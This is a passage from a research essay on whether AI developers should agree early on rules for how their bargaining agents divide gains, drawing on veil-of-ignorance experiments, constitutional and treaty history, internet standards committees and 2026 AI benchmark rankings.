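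The experiment shows that groups can usually reach consensus without knowing their positions. It doesn't show how much not knowing helped, because it didn't compare these groups with ones that already knew their incomes. The students also had nothing like a company's private forecasts, which could have given some of them a reason to hold out.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes five online studies with a total of 2,508 participants. They chose a principle for an AI assistant, and the choice would affect their own results. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, each working one of four fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and expected a bonus of up to £1.50 that grew with the harvest. They could tell the assistant to help the players on the worst fields or to collect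 as many trees as possible, which it did by working on the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others didn't.

As in the choice between the Nash rule and the faster rule, the option with the larger total leaves the weaker players with less. In the first four studies, participants who didn't know their field were more likely to help the worst-off. The table gives the effect as an odds ratio. A ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise support for helping the worst-off from 50 to 72 percent.

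| Study | Participants | Version | Choosing to help the worst-off | Repeating a choice against one's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 | No clear difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

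The larger studies found smaller effects, as often happens when researchers repeat a striking result. In study 5, participants still saw charts of the harvests that each principle would produce, but without a description of what each principle was for, they were not clearly more likely to help the worst-off. This suggests that people need such a description. Developers comparing two formulas known by their inventors' names might respond the same way.

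Fairness seems to have influenced participants' choices more than risk aversion did. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their decision accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices made without knowledge of the field, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. Participants gave their explanations after seeing the results of the round, so some may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons. But if the explanations are accurate, the bargaining models correctly predict that parties who don't know their positions will protect the worse-off, but wrongly attribute this to risk aversion. A large company may be less risk-averse than a person, and it may also care less about fairness to its rivals than these participants cared about fairness to their group.

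People who already know their position may get some of the same benefit by imagining that they don't. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues found that this exercise made people less self-serving when judging whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first.

Each participant in Weidinger and colleagues' studies chose alone. The other three players were bots, though participants believed they were people in every study except the fourth. No one else had to agree to the choice or could block it. The studies are therefore evidence about which principles people choose, but not about whether groups agree more often.

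### Whether the choice survives the news

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would want for another round. The informative cases are the people whose chosen principle had helped them the first time but would not help them again.

In study 2, 66 percent of people who had chosen to help the worst-off without knowing their field made the same choice after moving to a good field, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest and then moved to a poor field, 29 percent of those who had not known their original field repeated their choice, as did 33 percent of those who had. Choosing without knowing one's field thus went with a more lasting commitment to helping the worst-off, but not to maximizing the total harvest. Whether people keep to a principle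 may therefore depend at least as much on which one it is as on whether they knew their field when they chose it.

The gap between 66 and 30 percent probably overstates the effect of ignorance. Participants who knew they had a poor field had a selfish reason to help the worst-off, and the selfish ones switched when they got a good field. Those who chose without knowing their field had no such reason, so more of them had probably chosen out of fairness. The two groups may therefore have contained different kinds of people, and the comparison can't show that ignorance makes the same person more loyal.

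The second choice was also hypothetical. Participants earned nothing from it and broke no promise by switching, yet about a third of those who had chosen to help the worst-off without knowing their position changed their minds. A developer that learned its agents had no cap would be much more tempted to switch. It would also have a stronger reason to keep to the rule, since an agent that departs alone from a cooperation rule usually gets nothing.

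The lawsuit experiments offer no evidence on whether people keep promises after their fortunes diverge, because a settlement ended the game. Ligon and colleagues' study of households in Indian villages is a better guide, although those households expected their fortunes to change again.

### Language-model agents

Researchers do not yet seem to have run an experiment in which language models choose a rule for dividing gains either before or after learning which of them it favors. In one related experiment, Stastny and colleagues' trained agents failed to coordinate when they had learned different notions of joint welfare, but the agents had no chance to agree on one in advance.

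An experimenter could easily build a test of this kind from the ten-unit example. Two agents representing different companies would choose between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, and half of the pairs would first learn which agent had the cap. The experimenter could record which rule each agent preferred, how often the two agreed, and whether they followed the rule when they later divided the money. A model, unlike a student, can take part in both versions with no memory of the other. But its training data may include writing about Rawls and these experiments, and its answers might then reflect that writing more than how it would bargain for a client.

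The experimenter would also have to check that the agents use the information about their positions. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) examines how language models play games with hidden information. It groups decisions in which a model had the same seat and the same legal moves, then checks whether the model's move ever changed with the rest of the situation. In Liar's Dice, groups in which the move never changed made up 24 to 28 percent of decisions for a Qwen model, 26 to 39 percent for an OLMo model and 60 to 64 percent for a Mistral model. The same move may sometimes have been right in every situation. Still, if such a model chose the same rule before and after learning its position, it might be ignoring its position instead of reasoning impartially.

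Even a clear result would depend on the model and its instructions. It would also be more relevant to letting the agents choose the rule than to the timing argument, which is about developers.

### From students to companies

Professionals also show self-serving bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found it in contract negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Randall Kiser and colleagues studied 2,000 civil trials in California and found that 61 percent of plaintiffs and 24 percent of defendants had rejected an offer better than the result they got in court (cited in Stark and Milyavsky). Lawyers with more years of experience did no better. Cases that reach trial are an unusual sample, however, because most disputes settle and litigants who misjudge their chances are the most likely to refuse a settlement.

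Advisers may not correct the bias if they work for one side. Law students who argued an assigned side in a mock appeal tended to believe the law favored that side. Larger rewards for accuracy may not help much. Engel and Glöckner offered students playing prosecutors and defense lawyers 100 euros for predicting a court's ruling, and the bias remained. Companies have far more at stake, but so do practicing lawyers. Researchers who asked such lawyers to consider the weaknesses of their real cases could not reproduce the improvement seen among MBA students.

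Rates of agreement are harder to generalize from the laboratory to companies. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) reviewed the tasks researchers use to study failed negotiations and found that the tasks themselves push people toward agreement. A failure rate of 4 percent or 35 percent among students is therefore weak evidence of how often companies would fail to agree, although a large difference between two treatments may still indicate what helps people agree.

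Companies also come to negotiations with a history. Gächter and Riedl found that claims people had acquired earlier influenced their offers and concessions, even when those claims gave them no legal right to the money. A developer that has led the market for years may feel entitled to a larger share in a way that a student playing an assigned role does not.

The greatest difference between these experiments and negotiations among AI developers is how much participants know about their future positions. The tree harvesters got their fields by lottery, so before the draw none of them could predict their position better than the others. Developers have test results, sales figures and staff whose job is to predict where the company will stand. Babcock and colleagues point out a similar limit to their own work. Students can read about a collision before they learn which side they are on, but people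 in a real collision know immediately whether they were driving the car or riding the motorcycle.

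## The record of constitutions, treaties and standards committees

People who negotiate constitutions, treaties and technical standards usually know which side they are on, but they are often less sure which rule will serve that side best. Some have found out partway through the talks. Their negotiations provide a high-stakes test of the argument for agreeing on rules early, although their uncertainty was not randomly assigned.

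### Interests at the Philadelphia convention

The historian Charles Beard argued in 1913 that the men who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 were protecting their own property. In his account, merchants, lenders and holders of government debt supported a strong national government, while small farmers and debtors opposed it. If he was right, the delegates could predict the Constitution's effects on themselves much better than Buchanan and Tullock's theory assumes.

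McGuire and Ohsfeldt's *Economic Interests and the American Constitution* (1984) was the first rigorous statistical test of Beard's thesis, and it found voting patterns that generally matched the division he described. Their follow-up, *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (1986), estimates how each characteristic of a delegate changed the probability that he would support a particular measure. The characteristics included whether he owned slaves or government securities, the size of his state's slave population, and his distance from navigable water. Delegates who owned slaves, or represented people who did, were more likely to oppose measures that favored a national form of government. McGuire and Ohsfeldt tried more than 20 combinations of variables for each issue, and the direction of the significant effects generally stayed the same, except on the last three issues.

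Forrest McDonald, by contrast, had found no measurable relationship between specific interests and votes, and several studies had concluded that slaveholders favored national government. The evidence is thin because the convention recorded votes by state, so researchers have to infer how each delegate voted from diaries, debates and attendance records. A delegate's interests often coincided with those of his constituents, so it is hard to tell whose he was serving. Delegates also traded votes, so a delegate may have voted against his interest on one issue to protect it on another.

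Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, pointed out that earlier statistical studies had all relied on the same 16 roll calls. They inferred the votes again from primary sources, dropped absent delegates, and redrew the constituencies. They found that delegates' personal interests still mattered, but their constituents' interests mattered less than those studies claimed.

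How well delegates' interests predicted their votes also depended on the question. According to an Independent Institute review, one of the main findings of McGuire's 2003 book is that personal interests influenced specific clauses more than the Constitution's overall design. This is roughly what one would expect under a veil of uncertainty. A slaveholder could easily see what a ban on importing slaves would cost him, but could hardly tell how a two-chamber legislature would treat his grandchildren. Vermeule notes that delegates applied George Mason's argument about descendants to large and small states as well as to rich and poor.

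Delegates agreed even on the specific clauses, though they knew how these would affect their interests. According to the historian Merrill Jensen, the bitterest fight of the convention was over export duties, slavery and laws regulating shipping, and delegates from both North and South threatened to walk out. They reputedly settled it with a bargain in which delegates from the lower South accepted that Congress could regulate commerce by a simple majority, and northern delegates agreed to ban taxes on exports and to limit the national government's power to restrict slave imports.

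Baack, McGuire and Van Cott (2009) argue that the South misjudged this bargain and gained little from it. The simple-majority rule hurt southern interests, and the protection for slave imports was limited. The ban on export taxes was also worth less than it seemed, because a tax on imports has much the same effect. If Americans buy fewer foreign goods, foreigners earn fewer dollars to spend on southern tobacco and rice. The southern delegates knew what they exported and still chose poorly among the rules affecting those exports. A developer could likewise know that its agents will be uncapped and still misjudge which rule will benefit them more once other agents have adapted to it.

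### Reading uncertainty from the text of 16 constitutions

The Philadelphia studies measure what delegates stood to gain, but not how uncertain they were. The political scientists Louis Imbeau and Steve Jacob tried to measure uncertainty itself in the Veil of Ignorance Project, which they presented in a 2015 volume. The project's hypothesis is that uncertain drafters serve the general interest, an idea that *Uncertainty and the General Interest in the American Constitution* (Clercy 2015) traces to Buchanan and Tullock.

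The project's researchers reasoned that drafters are fairly sure they will keep their wealth, even surer they will keep their standing as knowledgeable people, but much less sure they will stay in office. Drafters should therefore find it easiest to agree on rules about political authority and should leave other questions to ordinary politics. If so, a constitution that deals mostly with authority suggests that its drafters were uncertain about their future positions. The researchers also counted provisions that give one person power over another, and provisions that deny someone a power, as signs of uncertainty.

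Two trained coders read 16 national constitutions, from the American one to Niger's of 2010, and extracted every passage that gives or denies somebody the capacity to do something. They found about 565 such passages per constitution and agreed closely on how to classify them.

| Share of passages | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rests on authority, not wealth or knowledge | 75% | United States, 85% | Switzerland, 62% |
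| Power is over another person | 47% | France, 55% | Switzerland, 37% |
| Passage denies a power instead of granting one | 4% | United States | Cameroon and Canada |

The researchers had expected the average constitution to score above half on all three measures, but it did so only on the first. That result is the least surprising, because any document that sets up a government will mostly be about authority. They set the third measure aside because it was only weakly related to the others, and combined the first two by counting passages that involve both authority and power over another person. The average constitution scored 36 percent on this combined measure. Switzerland's scored 26 percent, which the researchers acknowledged was odd because they had expected Switzerland to resemble Germany.

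To check the combined measure, they compared it with each country's level of democracy, on the theory that politicians in democracies are less sure of keeping power. Democracy predicted the scores significantly only after they also accounted for how long each regime had lasted. Together, the two factors explained about 35 percent of the variation. With only 16 countries, one or two unusual cases could change this result considerably.

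The American constitution scores near the top for uncertainty, although slaveholding helps explain how its drafters voted. Both findings can be right because, under the project's theory, drafters are surer of their property than of their political future. But the project's evidence of what drafters knew comes from the text they wrote, so using that text to show that their ignorance helped them agree would be circular. The sample also has no failed constitutions for comparison.

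### Antarctica and the deep seabed

Two sets of treaty negotiations allow something closer to a comparison over time, because both concerned minerals that nobody had yet mined, and expectations about those minerals changed during the talks.

| Agreement | What governments knew about the minerals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No deposit worth mining | Twelve countries signed, leaving minerals out |
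| UN declaration on the seabed, 1970 | Large deposits, but no mining industry | 108 votes to 0, with 14 abstentions |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | Likely miners and competing exporters known | 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions |
| Antarctic minerals convention, 1988 | Still no deposit worth mining | Never took effect |
| Revised seabed rules, 1994 | Mining no longer looked profitable soon | 121 votes to 0, with 7 abstentions |

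Seven of the countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The treaty did not require any country to give up a claim, but it barred new or enlarged claims while it was in force. The signatories also banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and allowed one another to inspect their stations. They did not mention mining. Not knowing what lay under the ice let them avoid the question of how to divide it, which would have been their most divisive issue, rather than helping them agree on an answer. Developers choosing a cooperation rule can't leave this question out, because the rule's purpose is to divide gains.

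The treaty also limited what a country could lose by guessing wrong. From 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any government entitled to vote at its meetings could demand a conference to review it. If an amendment approved there failed to take effect within two years, a country could withdraw. When 1991 arrived, no government called for a conference.

By then, the members had tried to settle the mining question separately. Oil prices had risen in the 1970s, and scientists drilling in the Ross Sea had found traces of gas. The members spent six years negotiating a minerals convention without knowing who would benefit, and adopted it in 1988. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, mainly on environmental grounds. They objected to mining itself, so uncertainty about who would gain did not save the convention, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead.

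Countries began the seabed negotiations with a similar lack of knowledge. Lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind" and called for countries to share its benefits, with particular regard for poorer ones. No country voted against the declaration, but it didn't settle who could mine, how much miners would pay or who would decide.

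Positions became clearer as governments negotiated those details between 1973 and 1982. Companies from the United States, Western Europe, Canada and Japan formed consortia and tested equipment. Canada, Zaire and other countries that exported the same metals from mines on land wanted limits on seabed production. Many developing countries wanted a share of the revenue and an international company to mine on their behalf. The final text gave each group something, but the United States voted against it. The Reagan administration objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale of mining technology, and a clause that would eventually let three-quarters of the members change the system for everyone.

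The negotiators nevertheless agreed on some rules after they knew their positions. A company applying to mine had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and the new Seabed Authority would choose which one to reserve for developing countries and the Authority's own mining company. The applicant had a reason to divide the area fairly because it did not know which site it would get. The rule was designed to create this uncertainty, as Vermeule's veil rules are.

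They also used their disagreement about how profitable mining would be. Under the 1982 terms, a company could choose to pay the Authority a share of its profits that rose with its return on investment. In the early years of a mine, the share was 35 percent on the portion of profits that represented a return below 10 percent, and 50 percent on the portion above 20 percent. Governments that predicted high profits could look forward to large payments, while those that predicted low profits could expect to pay little. Developers who disagree about whose agents will be stronger could similarly make payments depend on how the agents turn out, instead of arguing over a forecast.

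In 1994 governments dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and replaced the detailed payment terms with general principles. The United States signed the revised rules but did not ratify them. Metal prices had fallen, and commercial mining seemed far off. Governments thus agreed most easily when mining seemed remote, in 1970 and again in 1994. This pattern fits both the timing argument and the simpler explanation that people fight less over smaller sums. Many more governments also favored free markets by 1994.

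The 1970 declaration also suggests that an early agreement should contain specific rules. If AI developers agreed only that their agents should divide gains fairly, they would settle as little as the General Assembly did, because each developer could later say that fairness meant whichever rule favored its own agents.

### How commercial interest slowed internet standards

Standards committees offer better data than constitutions and treaties, because they make many similar decisions and some keep complete archives. The companies on them are also in a similar position to developers choosing a cooperation rule. They usually gain more from a shared standard than from none, but each would like the standard to be its own.

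In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards used to run the internet. Academics and government researchers dominated its early meetings. As the internet became commercial, the share of participants from the private sector rose from about 50 percent in 1993 to over 80 percent in 2001. The task force's committees work by "rough consensus", which requires well over half of the active participants to agree, but not all.

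To measure commercial interest, Simcoe took each committee's email list for the year before somebody submitted a proposal and calculated the percentage of senders' domains that ended in .com or .net. He called this the "suit-to-beard ratio". He then counted the days between each proposal's first draft and its last revision.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because committees with more companies might also have been working on harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore used a second type of document as a control. The task force also publishes informational and experimental documents, which go through the same review, often in the same committee, but carry no official endorsement. Companies have little reason to fight over them. If difficult technology were causing the delays, it should slow both types, whereas a conflict of interest should slow only the standards. In simplified form,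 his equation is

*T* = *αS* + *βC* + *τCS* + controls,

where *T* is the number of days, *C* is the commercial share in percentage points, and *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 for an unendorsed document. Each additional point of commercial share changes the time by *β* days for an unendorsed document and by *β* + *τ* days for a standard. The difference, *τ*, is the estimated effect of conflicting interests.

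Simcoe's main estimate of *τ* is 7.8 days per point. Multiplying this by the 30-point rise gives about eight months, for a process that took 2.1 years on average. The table shows how the estimate changes with the method.

| Method | Extra days per point | Extra days for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7.8 | 234 |
| Using only standards and unendorsed documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
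| Comparing documents within the same committee | 5.4 | 162 |
| Classifying documents by their authors' apparent original intent | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, with no control group | 4.2 | 126 |

The fourth method deals with the possibility that authors gave up on controversial standards and published them without endorsement. Standards use words such as "must" and "should" in a formal sense, so Simcoe used how often they appeared in the first draft to estimate what the authors had intended. This method gives the largest estimate, but also a very imprecise one.

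Standards took about 4.5 days longer per point, which accounts for about four and a half of the eight months over the whole period. The rest of the estimate comes from the comparison with unendorsed documents, which moved faster in more commercial committees (*β* = −3.3 in the main estimate), while standards did not. The control group also can't rule out every kind of technical difficulty. A standard has to specify exactly what products must do, and this may be harder in commercial fields even when writing an informational document is not.

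In Simcoe's theory, consensus takes too long only if the parties have conflicting interests and find it hard to compensate one another. He tested the second condition by looking at authors from universities and nonprofit organizations, who can't trade patent licenses or favors across several committees as large companies can. Their standards were delayed about five months more than companies' standards, again relative to unendorsed documents. This result agrees with the bargaining models in which side payments remove much of the harm caused by knowing one's position.

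Commercial interest had the largest effect on standards close to the applications people use, where companies were launching new products. Engineers had established the basic protocols underneath, such as the Internet Protocol, before commercial interest grew. Simcoe suggests this timing partly explains the internet's success as a platform for innovation.

Simcoe's paper is some of the best historical evidence for settling rules early, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ignorance. As a technology approaches the market, companies learn which standard would favor them, and they also have more money riding on the choice. The suit-to-beard ratio rises with both, so it can't separate their effects. A company that knew exactly which standard would favor it but had little at stake might have agreed quickly. The delays may also have had some benefit. Earlier drafts of the paper found that later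 authors cited slow standards more often, perhaps because the committees had improved them, or perhaps because important standards attract longer fights.

### Consensus as a war of attrition

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) explains such delays with a model in which two companies propose rival standards and each holds out until the other gives in. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. The companies can't compromise or pay each other, which is often realistic because standards bodies fear that side payments would break antitrust law. If the committee adopts a proposal of quality *q*, its sponsor receives *Wq* and the other company receives *Lq*, where *W* is greater than *L*. The paper measures vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, the winner's advantage divided by what the loser gets.

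A company with a better proposal gains more by winning, while its payoff from conceding depends only on its rival's proposal. It therefore holds out longer, and the better proposal wins. A company with a proposal of quality *q* concedes after

*t*(*q*) = (*v*/*r*) ln[*μ*/*K*(*q*)],

where *r* is the discount rate, *μ* is the average quality of proposals, and *K*(*q*) is the chance that a proposal is better than *q* multiplied by the average quality of those that are. The delay is proportional to *v*, so doubling the winner's advantage doubles the wait.

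Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and the winner gets 50 percent more than the loser. A company with an average proposal will hold out for 2.7 years. One with a proposal of quality 1.9 will hold out for about ten years, although by then its proposal can be at most slightly better than its rival's. The next table uses their formulas to compare the expected quality of the chosen standard, discounted for delay, under this contest and under a coin toss at the start.

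| Winner's advantage | War of attrition | Immediate coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 1.18 | 1.50 |

Holding out reveals the better proposal with little loss when the winner's advantage is small, but when the advantage is large, the delay loses more value than the better proposal adds. In between, the companies do best by arguing for a limited time and then tossing a coin. With an advantage of 20 percent, they should wait about ten months before the toss, which raises the expected value to 1.55.

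The companies may be able to agree on the coin toss only if they do so early. Farrell and Simcoe point out that a company with a good proposal will want the contest to continue, so the two are unlikely to agree on a coin toss once each knows how good its own proposal is. Before they know, both will often prefer a coin toss. Developers could therefore agree on how to break a deadlock before they agree on a cooperation rule or put any work into a favorite. They would lose little by tossing a coin between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, since both divide the full 10 units and a long standoff would reveal hardly anything about which is better. Farrell and Simcoe also suggest giving a neutral participant the deciding vote, because companies may not accept an openly random decision and may submit weak proposals if they expect one.

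Another remedy is to start before companies have much to defend, which Farrell's *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (1996) lists among the ways to reduce delay. Vested interests grow as companies install equipment and develop proprietary knowledge, so starting later makes agreement take longer. But people who write a standard early know less about what it will need to do. The designers of an early version of the Internet Protocol gave each address 32 bits, which allowed about 4.3 billion addresses, and the internet later needed more.

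Committees sometimes end a deadlock by adopting both proposals, as one did when it put two rival protocols into a standard for computer modems. This can work for equipment if somebody builds a converter. A cooperation rule with two formulas would not work unless the agents also had a way to choose between them, because otherwise each agent would pick the formula that favored it. Some committees never agree. One group working on short-range wireless networks disbanded after three years because two rival factions, each with its own consortium, would not compromise.

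### Declaring patent terms before the choice

A company that owns a patent can charge much more once a standard requires its invention, because manufacturers can no longer switch to an alternative. Some standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to state their maximum price before the committee chooses a technology. VITA, a trade association that writes computer hardware standards, put such a policy into effect in May 2007. Critics predicted that these policies would burden an already slow process.

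Contreras (2013), in *Technical Standards and Ex Ante Disclosure*, examined three standards bodies and found that early disclosure did no measurable harm to the number of standards they produced, the time their staff spent or the quality of the results. This answers the critics but doesn't show that early disclosure made the work faster. Farrell and Simcoe's model gives a reason to expect that it would, since a limit on royalties reduces the winner's advantage.

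Without such a requirement, companies often disclose patents late. *Assessing IPR Disclosure within Standard Setting* examined the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which is responsible for some of the world's main mobile phone standards. Most members did not officially disclose potentially relevant patents until after the institute had published the standard, though the delay has been shrinking.

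Early disclosure supports an argument for acting early that doesn't depend on the parties' ignorance. Everyone learns who owns what and how much they intend to charge. Disclosure helps because the owner has to commit itself while others can still choose a different technology. Similarly, a developer that already expects to dominate a market might accept limits on its agents' demands while customers and rivals still have alternatives, but refuse them later.

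### Missing failures and easy early questions

Negotiations that fail early leave few records. The Antarctic minerals convention is easy to study because governments finished writing it, but historians may never hear of talks that collapsed at the first meeting. If many attempts at early agreement failed this way, the surviving cases make it look easier than it was. The record could also make early agreement look harder than it was, because a rule that everyone accepted at once may attract less attention than one that took ten years of argument.

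Simcoe's archive is unusual because it includes the failures. Of the 2,601 proposals he studied, 933 expired without publication, and 25 of the 249 committees published nothing. His main estimates leave out the expired proposals because it isn't certain which were meant as standards. When he included them, using the wording of the first drafts to estimate which were meant as standards, commercial interest still slowed standards relative to unendorsed documents. But this calculation assumes that the expired proposals would eventually have been published, and it can't include problems that nobody brought to the task force because agreement seemed hopeless.

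Early and late negotiations also differ in ways besides what the parties know. Twelve governments negotiated the Antarctic Treaty, most of which already had scientists working together on the continent, while around 150 took part in the seabed talks. The Antarctic signatories could keep most of their promises by doing nothing, whereas the seabed negotiators had to design an industry and a body to regulate it. The internet task force grew much larger in the same years it became more commercial. Simcoe adjusted for the year of each proposal and for how busy its committee was, but nobody can make similar adjustments when comparing only two treaties.

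Negotiators also tend to settle easy questions first and postpone the rest, as the Antarctic signatories did with minerals and as the Veil of Ignorance Project's theory predicts people drafting constitutions will do. Early agreements would then succeed more often even if not knowing whom the rules would favor made no difference.

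## How uncertain AI developers still are about their future positions

Companies that write internet standards have taken longer to agree when more of them had products at stake. AI developers already sell products, so they know something about their positions. The argument for agreeing on cooperation rules early depends on how well developers can predict their future positions when their agents bargain with one another, and on whether they could work out from those positions which rule to prefer.

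### Who has led on capability

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and the top spot changes hands often. In the second half of 2025, xAI took first place with Grok 4 in July, OpenAI with GPT-5 in August and Google with Gemini 3 Pro in November. The next table lists the leading model at five points in 2026 and the best model from any other company.

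| Date in 2026 | First place | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, 50 | Anthropic, 49 |
| June 7 | Anthropic, 61.4 | OpenAI, 60.2 |
| October 27 | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 |
| October 28 | Google, 59 | Anthropic, 58 |
| November 10 | Anthropic, 65 | Google, 59 |

The January scores come from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the June scores from a copy of the index in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*. Anthropic was also first on September 1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), and on October 27, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index. Anthropic may therefore have led for almost five months without a break. Google took first place the next day, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced, and kept it for less than two weeks. Anthropic returned to first place on November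 10, according to *刚刚，Claude Fable 5.2 登顶世界第一，一夜斩杀 Opus 5.5* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. First place changed companies at least six times in the sixteen months from July 2025, or about once every three months.

Google's brief lead would have been hard to predict even a month earlier. Until the end of September, its best model was 12 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) then reported that a new Google model had tied with Astra, and four weeks later another Google model ranked first.

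Some of this movement comes from changes to the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its mix of tests in early September and again in October. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 on September 30, but 57 and 50, respectively, on the October version. Raschka, a machine learning researcher who republishes the index, warns that differences in scores between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Most of the leads in the table are about one point, so a different choice of tests could have reversed them.

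Other companies led on other measures in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first when users voted between anonymous answers on the website Arena, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) rated it poor at software engineering. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked behind models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot on the office-work test in Artificial Analysis's index. Office work probably resembles commercial negotiation more than physics problems do, but none of these tests measures how well a model bargains.

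Leads look more durable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to track progress across many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, attributes that acceleration to OpenAI alone. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and dominated the index for a while. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025 and then took the lead. On this reading, the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in about two years because each company had a long period of faster progress. The scores are also imprecise. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4.

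### Customers move more slowly

A company's customers may affect its bargaining position more than its benchmark scores do. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a large stake in Anthropic, has estimated each company's share of what businesses spend on language models.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI once during those two years, while first place on the benchmarks changed repeatedly. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the most widely used consumer chatbot from its release in November 2022 through the end of 2025, even when xAI and Google had higher-scoring models. Market positions therefore seem to last longer than benchmark ranks, although businesses shifted a lot of spending in only two years. Menlo Ventures gains if Anthropic looks successful, so its estimates deserve some caution.

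### How long a lead predicts the future

These records suggest a rough forecast of who will be ahead. Suppose two developers swap the lead at random, and that the leader is equally likely to lose it in any month. If leads last *L* months on average, the chance that today's leader is also ahead *t* months from now is

*p*(*t*) = ½ + ½*e*^(−2*t*/*L*).

In the ten-unit example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule favors the agent without a cap. Suppose whichever developer is ahead has the uncapped agent. With square-root valuations, both developers prefer the Nash rule as long as the leader's chance of staying ahead is below about 0.58. The last column of the next table shows how far in the future the rule would have to take effect for the chance to be that low.

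| Average length of a lead | Leader's chance of being ahead in 3 months | In 12 months | Delay needed for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.57 | 0.50 | 3 months |
| 12 months | 0.80 | 0.57 | 11 months |
| 24 months | 0.89 | 0.68 | 22 months |
| 60 months | 0.95 | 0.84 | 55 months |

The delay is always about nine-tenths of the average lead. If bargaining positions followed first place on the Artificial Analysis index, developers could agree on a rule that took effect in three months. If bargaining positions followed business spending, which is closer to the 24-month row, the delay would have to be almost two years. With a twelve-month delay, the leader in the 24-month row would still have about a 0.7 chance of being ahead and would want about 0.29 units in compensation for accepting the Nash rule. Its rival would pay up to about 0.62 units, so the two could still agree if side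 payments were possible.

The formula treats every change of leader as luck. A leader would be more secure than the formula implies if its models helped it build better ones faster than its rivals could. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through work done by AI. These breakthroughs might extend the leader's advantage or give the lead to whichever company found them first.

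### What developers know about themselves

Developers can also forecast their own positions better than outsiders can from public information. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published measurements of its models going back to 2023, including three from August, September and November that it had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had published a similar chart that also included an unreleased model.

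Outsiders can't easily work out such results from a company's computing power. 机器之心 also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said people often overestimate the computation used to train the company's models. Most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less.

A developer with a strong unreleased model therefore has reason to think it is more likely to lead next quarter than the table suggests. But it doesn't know what its rivals have, and they may have reached the same conclusion about themselves. If developers are all overconfident in this way, they could pick Kalai-Smorodinsky, which is the worse rule for both when their odds are even. A model that is ready today matters less for a rule that takes effect several years from now, because competitors will have had time to build several more models.

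### Which advantages affect the choice of rule

Having the best model doesn't necessarily mean a developer will gain under a particular cooperation rule. Whether an agent has a cap depends mostly on its principal. An agent buying a sofa for a household can use only one, and an agent selling a factory's output can sell no more than the factory makes. A developer that serves both buyers and sellers in many industries will have capped agents in some negotiations and uncapped agents in others, however capable they are. A developer that mainly serves households may be able to predict that its agents will usually be capped.

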